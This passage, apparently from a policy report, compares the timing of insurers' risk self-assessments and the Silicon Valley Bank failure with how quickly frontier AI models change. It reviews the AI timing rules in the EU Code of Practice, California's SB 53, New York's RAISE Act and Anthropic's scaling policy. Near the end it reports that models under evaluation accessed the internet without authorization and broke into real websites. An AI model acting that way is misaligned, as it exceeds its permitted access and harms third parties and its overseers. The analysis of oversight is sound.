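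EIOPA's guidance came late, about sixteen months after the first lockdowns in Europe. EIOPA opened a consultation on a draft statement on 23 December 2020 (EIOPA, 2020), adopted the final text on 16 June 2021 and published it on 19 July. By then, every insurer on a yearly schedule had reached at least one regular ORSA since the pandemic began. In the notice announcing the statement, *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), EIOPA acknowledged that most insurers had probably already included the pandemic in their assessments, and that some national supervisors had issued their own guidance.

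*No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021), by the European trade association Insurance Europe, agreed that insurers should assess their solvency in light of the pandemic, but argued that existing law covered most of the supervisory statement's proposed requirements. It also argued that the pandemic was not a new risk in itself but affected risks that insurers already had. Both points are fair, and the second also supports the use of preset triggers, since an insurer that tracked its investment losses and claims would have reacted to the pandemic without a trigger for pandemics.

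The EIOPA statement did settle some practical matters. An insurer should keep asking, as the situation develops, whether it needs an ad hoc ORSA. Signs that it does include material changes in its market or credit risk, worse results in the lines of insurance that the pandemic affected most, and major changes to its products or plans. These examples describe outside events far better than those in the 2015 guidelines. An insurer that is unsure can consult its supervisor before deciding.

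EIOPA also accepted that an ad hoc ORSA may cover only part of the business. The insurer has to consider whether it needs the full assessment or can concentrate on certain risks and their effects, such as whether it will keep meeting its capital requirement. Insurers can therefore respond to a trigger with much less work. A life insurer worried about falling interest rates could recalculate the effect on its long-term guarantees and leave the rest of the assessment for its regular date. The danger is that staff examine only the risks they already suspect. For example, closed courts and delayed medical treatment could affect later claims in ways that a review of investments would miss.

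EIOPA expected most insurers to use scenarios that looked at least three years ahead and to record their main uncertainties. An insurer with material exposure should consider several degrees of severity, including possible lawsuits over what its policies covered. For example, a business-interruption policy might or might not pay when a government closed a restaurant. An insurer could use the reassessment to work out whether it would survive losing in court, even though reassessing could not settle the legal question.

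EIOPA wrote that its recommendations would apply, with adaptations, to similar future situations. An insurer can therefore add them to its ORSA policy now, including the option of a partial assessment, instead of waiting for guidance in the next crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank, served mainly technology and life-science companies. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, or about 72 percent a year. At that rate, an assessment based on year-old figures would cover less than three fifths of the bank's current assets.

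Customers deposited large amounts of cash while interest rates were low, and SVB invested most of it in long-term securities. Those securities lost value when rates rose in 2022, and customers began to withdraw their money. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

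The Federal Reserve (2023) finished the review on 28 April 2023, using staff who had not supervised SVB. It found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. It also criticized its own supervision at length, and much of that criticism concerns delay.

Supervisors' scheduled hours on SVB fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020 while the bank was growing, according to the Federal Reserve, partly because of the pandemic. In early 2021 SVB moved into the group of banks that receive closer supervision, and its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20. The first assessment the new team had to work with, issued in May 2021, was based on examination work from the autumn of 2020, when the bank was much smaller.

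SVB crossed the $100 billion threshold for stricter rules in June 2021. The threshold applies to average assets over four quarters, so a fast-growing bank crosses it late. If a bank reports $70 billion, $85 billion, $105 billion and $130 billion in successive quarters, its average is $97.5 billion, still below the threshold, although its current assets are far above it. The rules then gave SVB time to prepare, so its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024, more than two years after it crossed the threshold and the year after it failed.

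The Federal Reserve had some room to depart from the transition period. The capital plan rule in the Code of Federal Regulations allows it to apply the rule's requirements to a company on a different date because of the company's risk profile, provided it gives notice. But this power is of little use if the staff who would use it expect their superiors to disapprove, and the review found that supervisors did not want to appear to impose large-bank standards early, given the direction that policymakers had set.

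Supervisors were also slower to respond to new information when they had recently completed a routine rating. In November 2021 an examination of SVB's access to cash led to six formal findings, all on basic weaknesses. Staff questioned whether they could reasonably lower the bank's rating, because it had received a satisfactory one in July. The first downgrade since 2017 came in August 2022, after the Federal Reserve postponed the new ratings by six months. Supervisors also took more than seven months to prepare an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

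SVB had already had warnings from its own preset limits. On and off from 2017, it exceeded its limit on long-term exposure to changes in interest rates. In April 2022, management dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. From July 2022, SVB also repeatedly failed its internal tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis. Management arranged additional funding too slowly and switched to less conservative assumptions.

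These are the review's clearest findings for anyone designing internal triggers. A numerical limit is useful only if the firm cannot make a breach disappear by changing the calculation. The obvious protection is to require someone outside the business unit to approve any change of method soon after a breach, and to report results under both the old and new methods for a while. SVB's supervisors could have provided some of that outside scrutiny, but they accepted the bank's description of its failed cash tests as an "operational" matter. The review concluded that the shortfall broke a regulation and that the supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

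The SVB case only partly supports more frequent assessments. Supervisors lacked timely assessments in 2020 and 2021. But by the time SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and a February 2023 presentation to the Federal Reserve's board had identified it as a large firm with significant risks. More assessments in late 2022 would mostly have confirmed what supervisors already knew, and they needed to act sooner on the assessments they had.

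The case also does not show that self-assessment fails, or that a significant-change trigger would have saved the bank. The review covered a whole system of supervision in which several things had changed at once. Since 2018 the Federal Reserve had reduced the requirements for banks of SVB's size, and its staff felt pressure to collect more evidence before criticizing a bank. The review cautions that such causes are difficult to separate on the basis of one failure. The Federal Reserve also wrote the review with hindsight and in only about six weeks.

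An earlier stress test might not have caught the problem either, because even a timely assessment can test for the wrong risk. SVB got into trouble because interest rates rose, but in all the scenarios the Federal Reserve used in the first half of 2020, the rate on ten-year government bonds fell below 1 percent.

The final run on SVB was also too fast for any reassessment. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank to fail in 2008, lost about $19 billion of deposits in 16 days. SVB lost more than twice that in one day. A 30-day deadline starting from SVB's announcement on 8 March would have ended on 7 April, four weeks after the bank closed.

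## How much frontier AI changes between two annual assessments

Silicon Valley Bank grew by about 72 percent a year, and its supervisors' assessments fell behind. Leading AI developers also change quickly, but no single figure like total assets measures how much. They release new models every few weeks, each generation can do longer and harder tasks, and employees or selected customers often use a model before the public can. These changes need to be measured separately, because a developer can release five models that add little to what its best model could already do, or make a large advance and release nothing for months.

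### Releases

The table lists the main launches over about a year from two leading frontier AI developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). Most of the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the latest comes from its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The OpenAI dates up to July come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, and the September date comes from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

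| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | |
| 5 March | | GPT-5.4 |
| Early April | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organizations only) | |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | |
| 23 April | | GPT-5.5 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, with Mythos 5 (restricted) | |
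| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | |
| 9 July | | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, with Mythos 5.1 (restricted) | |
| 3 September | | GPT-6 Astra (selected customers first) |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | |
| By late November | Claude Fable 5.2, with Mythos 5.2 (restricted) | GPT-6.2 Astra |

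In the first eleven months of 2026, Anthropic launched twelve models for general use, and the longest gap between launches was 58 days. Epoch AI gives the same launch dates as Anthropic for the seven Claude models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. OpenAI never went more than eleven weeks without a new main model from December to September, although Constellation Research thought in September that it had fallen behind its rivals' pace.

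The trackers disagree much more about how many releases there were. For Anthropic in 2026, the count is six if it includes only new versions of the top model on general sale, twelve if it also includes the cheaper models, and sixteen if it adds the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic's release notes omit Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counts the "Pro", "Mini" and "Nano" versions of OpenAI's models separately, so it lists thirteen models from December to July, while the table has five launches. The technology news site 9to5Mac also mentions a GPT-5.3 Instant that is missing from Epoch AI's list.

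Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. Fable 5.2 came out less than three months after Fable 5.1, but by Anthropic's figures it raised the score on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, from 32.4 to 49.1 percent. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance jobs, the score rose from 17.9 to 41.3 percent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 percent of tasks on a test of operating a computer, taking about 75 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra, eight weeks later, completed 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task.

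Other launches mainly lowered the price. Anthropic described Opus 5 as nearly as capable as Fable 5 at half the cost. A launch like that may barely change what the most dangerous user could do, but it can greatly increase how many people use a capable model and how often.

### Capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by their time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50 percent.

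A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model usually finishes them much sooner. The model's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

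Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The two reports are reasonably consistent. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, and the second report came 21 months after the release of the 50-minute model, so each doubling took a little over four months. This is only a rough check, because the tasks changed.

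If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

| Months since the coverage date | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

A time horizon measures ability on certain tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It does not measure risk, so a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger. A model can become much better at fixing programs without becoming any more useful to someone who wants to make a poison, and better safeguards can lower the risk while ability rises. A small gain in ability can also raise the risk a lot if it lets a model break into systems that had been safe from it. The growth figures do show how different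 the model may be from the one in the last assessment.

They also depend on how METR estimates the length of its tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a blogger, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If 3.6 months is wrong by that much, a year's growth is between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate matters more for judging how quickly an assessment goes out of date.

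Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal increases in difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens comparisons with the early years of the trend more than recent comparisons, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

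The biggest doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation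 implied.

A 10-fold yearly growth rate is well supported for tasks with checkable answers but probably too high for messier work. Slower growth on messier work is only partly reassuring, because success at breaking into a computer system can be checked.

### A second measure of capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for earlier kinds of models was 6 points a year.

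The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, which is consistent because each doubling can correspond to a fixed number of points. A recent model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Average progress adds 1.2 points in a month, which is well within that margin, 3.5 in three months, and 14 in a year, which is far more than measurement error could explain. By this measure, monthly reassessments of general ability would mostly pick up noise, but an easily detectable change would go unassessed between yearly ones.

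Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be smaller in fields where correct answers are harder to verify than in programming and mathematics. It also changed its method on 4 November 2026, so scores from different months may not match exactly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points overall, but a software engineering score 3 points below that of Fable 5.1.

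The pace can also change at one company without changing across the industry. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the finding that capabilities at Anthropic, measured with an internal version of Epoch AI's index, improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

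Epoch AI's public trend shows no such doubling up to June 2026, possibly because OpenAI and Google held the top score throughout 2025 and Anthropic took it only with Fable 5. A company that is catching up can speed up a great deal before the industry's best score rises any faster. A supervisor who bases the assessment interval on industry averages could therefore choose one that is too long for the company changing fastest.

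### Use before general release

Anthropic began giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It said in the launch announcement that questions on some dangerous topics would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

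For those two months, organizations outside Anthropic were using a model more capable than any on general sale. A rule that required an assessment only before general release would not have covered this use. METR did test an early version and published a result on 8 May, warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group first, launching it on 3 September for customers in its Daybreak program. Constellation Research described it as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capability. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* also describes a rollout that began with business customers who had Daybreak access. One model can therefore have several release dates, and the earliest may matter most if the first users get the fewest restrictions.

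Internal deployment starts even earlier. According to Cotra, Anthropic employees informally estimated that internal models made them about twelve times as productive. People tend to be bad at estimating their own productivity, but the estimates at least show that staff relied heavily on these models.

Deployment can also change without a new model, and a count of model launches would miss those changes. On 23 March Anthropic let some subscribers give Claude control of their computers. In July it enabled Claude to send email and edit files in Microsoft 365, and to run scheduled tasks while all the user's devices were offline. It also revised Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they blocked fewer harmless questions.

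Access can also shrink. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launching them, and restored them on 1 July. A yearly assessment with a December coverage date would not describe the suspension or the conditions during it unless the company added an account of the year's events.

### The age of an assessment

The earlier formula for assessment age assumed yearly reports, but it works for any schedule. If reports come every *T* months with a preparation lag of *L* months, the age of the supervisor's latest report rises steadily from *L* to *T* + *L*, so it averages *L* + *T*/2. Assuming the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the last column of the table shows how much it would grow by the time each report reached its greatest age.

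| Interval *T* | Lag *L* | Age of the latest report | Average age | Growth at the greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 12 months | 1 month | 1 to 13 months | 7 months | 12-fold |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 to 8 months | 5 months | 4.7-fold |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 to 4 months | 2.5 months | 2.2-fold |

Debates about reporting frequency tend to overlook the lag, although cutting it by a month lowers the average age of the information by a full month, twice as much as cutting the interval by a month. A developer that reports once a year with a one-month lag gives its supervisor information that is seven months old on average, compared with nine months for a developer that reports every six months with a six-month lag.

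Testing limits how short the lag can be. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. It also does not measure every model, and in May 2026 it listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 six weeks after launching it, so an assessment that waits for outside measurements may describe a model the company has already replaced.

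### An AI developer on an insurer's calendar

Suppose a developer with Anthropic's launch dates reported on the example insurer's schedule, with a coverage date of 31 December and a filing date of 1 July. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses this schedule. The report covering the company as of 31 December 2025 would be filed on 1 July 2026 and remain the latest until 1 July 2027. The best public model at the coverage date would be Opus 4.5, launched in November 2025. The table lists the models the report would miss.

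| Model | Already launched when the report arrives? | Months from launch to the next report |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 16 |
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | Yes | 15 |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes | 13 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (restricted) | Yes | 13 |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | 12 |
| Opus 5 | No | 11 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (restricted) | No | 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | No | 9 |
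| Sonnet 5.5 | No | 9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | 9 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (restricted) | No | 7 to 8 |

The report is badly out of date when it arrives because the company has already launched six newer models for general use and two restricted ones. Opus 4.5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5 scores 162, a gap of almost a year of progress at the industry's usual rate. By early December 2026 the supervisor's figures would be eleven months old, enough time for the industry's time horizon to grow about eightfold.

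Some models might never get a full assessment. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each became the company's best public model and were then surpassed between the two coverage dates. The next report will describe the company as of 31 December 2026, when its best public model is likely to be Fable 5.2 or something newer. Insurers rarely have this problem because their policies usually last long enough to be on the books at some year-end. A developer could cover these models by describing every model it had deployed during the year, but by then the supervisor could influence only what the company did next.

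As with the insurer that bought a rival, the supervisor would know about the public launches but not the developer's own judgment of them.

An insurer's report also includes projections, and an AI developer could likewise forecast its progress. A forecast by Cotra, who works at METR, gives some idea of how accurate this might be. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she considered this much too low because METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported up to 27 hours on its harder tasks, quite close to her original forecast. A developer's report could therefore have usefully forecast general progress a year ahead. But a supervisor could not have learned from a single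 measure of ability that in April the company would have a model it considered unsafe to sell to the public.

### A yearly report that added updates

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, has already had to publish updates between its annual editions. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025. The stated reason for the updates was that the field moves too quickly for a single annual publication to keep pace, since significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks.

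The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. This let the writers respond to new evidence without revising the whole report, much as a European insurer can limit an ad hoc ORSA to the risks that have changed. The comparison with self-assessment is limited, because the writers are independent experts who rely mainly on published research. They have less reason than a company to delay bad news, but they also know less about models that companies are still using only internally. Even so, the first update came more than eight months after the report it updated.

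## The timing rules AI developers already follow

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws with timing rules for frontier AI developers, and some developers have set further rules for themselves. Most of these rules combine a schedule with triggers, much as insurance rules do. The yearly cycle usually applies only to a developer's general policy for managing risk. Assessments of particular models follow launches or come every three to six months.

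### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns that duty into detailed commitments. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the timing rules below. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so it has to show compliance another way.

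Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies. It enforces the Act rather than the Code, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Act's rules for these models applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. On that timetable, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026 for every Claude and OpenAI model launched in the past year.

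Each signatory to the Code adopts a Framework, a document that describes how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. Measure 1.3 requires the signatory to assess its Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or when it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it, "whichever is sooner". That phrase avoids the ambiguity of the bare "or" in the Arkansas insurance law. The Code does not specify whether an early assessment restarts the 12 months.

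The yearly assessment covers the company's methods more than its models. Staff check whether the Framework suits the models the company has now and expects to have over the next 12 months, and they record any times the company departed from it. A company that changes the Framework must do so without undue delay and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

Companies test their models on a faster schedule. Under Measure 1.2, a company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Framework. These points can depend on time, training compute (the amount of computation used to train the model), stages of development, or who has access. A company might test a model each time its training compute doubles, when employees start using it, and when it gains internet access. EIOPA expects much the same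 of insurers. This testing also starts long before a model's release, although the Code does not require the company to send the AI Office each result as it comes in.

If those tests, an incident or later monitoring raise concerns, the company can widen the assessment or carry out a full one. In a full assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The company must carry out a full assessment at least before it first places a model on the market and whenever the model's report needs an update. It may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

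### Updating a Model Report

Signatories put the results in a Model Report, the document on a model's systemic risks that they give the AI Office. Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a new use or a serious incident can provide such grounds. A near miss involving a similar model can too, so an event at one developer could oblige another to update its report.

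The deadline depends on whether the company caused the change. If it deliberately alters a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. After an incident or a discovery, it only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time". A US bank holding company gets 30 days for the equivalent task. The looser wording is understandable, because investigating an unfamiliar failure can take longer than recalculating a capital plan, but it will make it hard for the AI Office to show that an update is late.

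Measure 7.6 also contains a schedule. A company must update the report at least every six months for a model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update in three situations:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts, under criteria in the Code, as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

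These exceptions make the six-month rule closer to a trigger than it first appears. An insurer has to repeat its ORSA even after an uneventful year, while an AI developer with an unchanged model has nothing to file. The first exception saves pointless work, but it relies on the developer's own judgment that nothing has changed, which a review on a fixed date is supposed to test.

If developers release models as often as they did in 2026, the six-month update might rarely come due. Anthropic never kept the same best public model for three months that year, and every new model needs its own Model Report when it reaches the European market. If "most capable" covers only a company's top model, Anthropic would not have had to make any six-monthly updates. If it covers the top few, Fable 5, launched on 9 June, would need an update on 9 December. The schedule matters more for a developer that releases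 a model and then improves it quietly for a year.

The Code requires a company to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and an updated report within five business days of confirming it. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. Those three weeks are short by insurance standards, but if Anthropic had used the full extension for Opus 4.8, which launched on 28 May, the complete report could have arrived on 18 June, nine days after Fable 5 replaced that model.

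In a Model Report, the company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in ability and behavior. In its Framework, it estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Like the projections in an ORSA, these estimates give the supervisor information to use between reports. They could be especially useful to the AI Office because, unlike a general forecast of capability, they concern when a model might become dangerous.

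The Code has no fixed date for revision. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a web version of the chapter, the Code's chairs recommend reviews on a regular schedule, such as every two years, so that companies know what to expect. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. The six-month interval might no longer be suitable then, but much of the chapter would still apply, because its instructions to watch for changes in capability do not depend on what today's models can do.

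### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training. It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

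The developer must review this framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe what will prompt an update and how the developer decides whether it has modified a model enough to require a new report. As in Europe, the company writes its own definition of a significant change, but in California the public can read the definition.

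Reports on models follow releases rather than a yearly cycle. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and a large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It can put these in the system card, the document that AI companies usually publish with a new model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to selected customers, like that of Mythos Preview, therefore generally counts, and the developer cannot wait for the general release to publish its report.

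The law has a separate schedule for models used inside the company. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing. The law sets no maximum interval for that schedule and does not require the office to approve it. A developer that chose to report yearly would have to argue that this was reasonable, which would be difficult given how much models change in a year.

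SB 53's arrangement is almost the reverse of the one in US insurance law. The Model Act sets how often an insurer must assess its risks but lets the regulator decide whether to request the report. SB 53 sets a schedule for the summary but leaves the timing of the assessment to the developer's own framework. A summary filed on time could therefore describe old work, or report that the developer had done no new assessment that quarter. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot see how old the assessments are.

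California gave its own officials yearly duties too. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. A yearly cycle suits this work better than it suits assessing the models, because the legislature sits every year and a threshold that changed every month would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

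### New York and federal law

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, to oversee developers.

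That department also regulates New York's insurers and receives their ORSA reports, so the new office will have colleagues with long experience reading firms' risk self-assessments. They will know the limits of a yearly filing and the advantage of requesting documents between filings. Their skills will not transfer completely, because insurance examiners can compare a firm's estimates with decades of claims, and AI has no comparable record.

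Federal law could still displace some of these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated standard counts as complying with the state rule, but if it then misses a federal deadline, it also violates California law.

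### Deadlines after an incident

The shortest deadlines in all three places apply to incidents. Under the EU Code, the time allowed for a first report depends on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
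| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines also apply if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. A death gets more time than a power failure, possibly because a quick warning can limit the damage from a stolen model or an attack on a power grid, while the cause of a death often takes longer to establish. After its first report, the company reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

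California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the Code would require a report within five days, but SB 53 would count the theft itself as a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or injury.

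All of these deadlines start when the developer discovers or determines something, which can take a long time. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of the company's August assessment, gives an example. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A two-day deadline would have made no difference before then. For incidents, therefore, the quality of the developer's monitoring can matter more than the length of the deadline.

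An incident report also covers much less than a reassessment. It describes what happened and what the company did about it. In a reassessment, the company considers whether its earlier judgment of the model was wrong. Under the EU Code, it reports its conclusion in an updated Model Report, for which the only time limit is a "reasonable" one.

### Anthropic's change from three months to six

Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has had timing rules since 2023. The first version required a comprehensive round of evaluations after every three months of improvements to a trained model, or earlier if effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

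In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, but says the delay let staff improve their methods and produced better results. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

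The three days hardly matter, but the same review contains stronger evidence that the evaluations needed more work. Some of them left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. An evaluation with that flaw can make a dangerous model look safe, and running it twice as often would repeat the mistake. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but it was judging its own work and had an interest in a lighter schedule.

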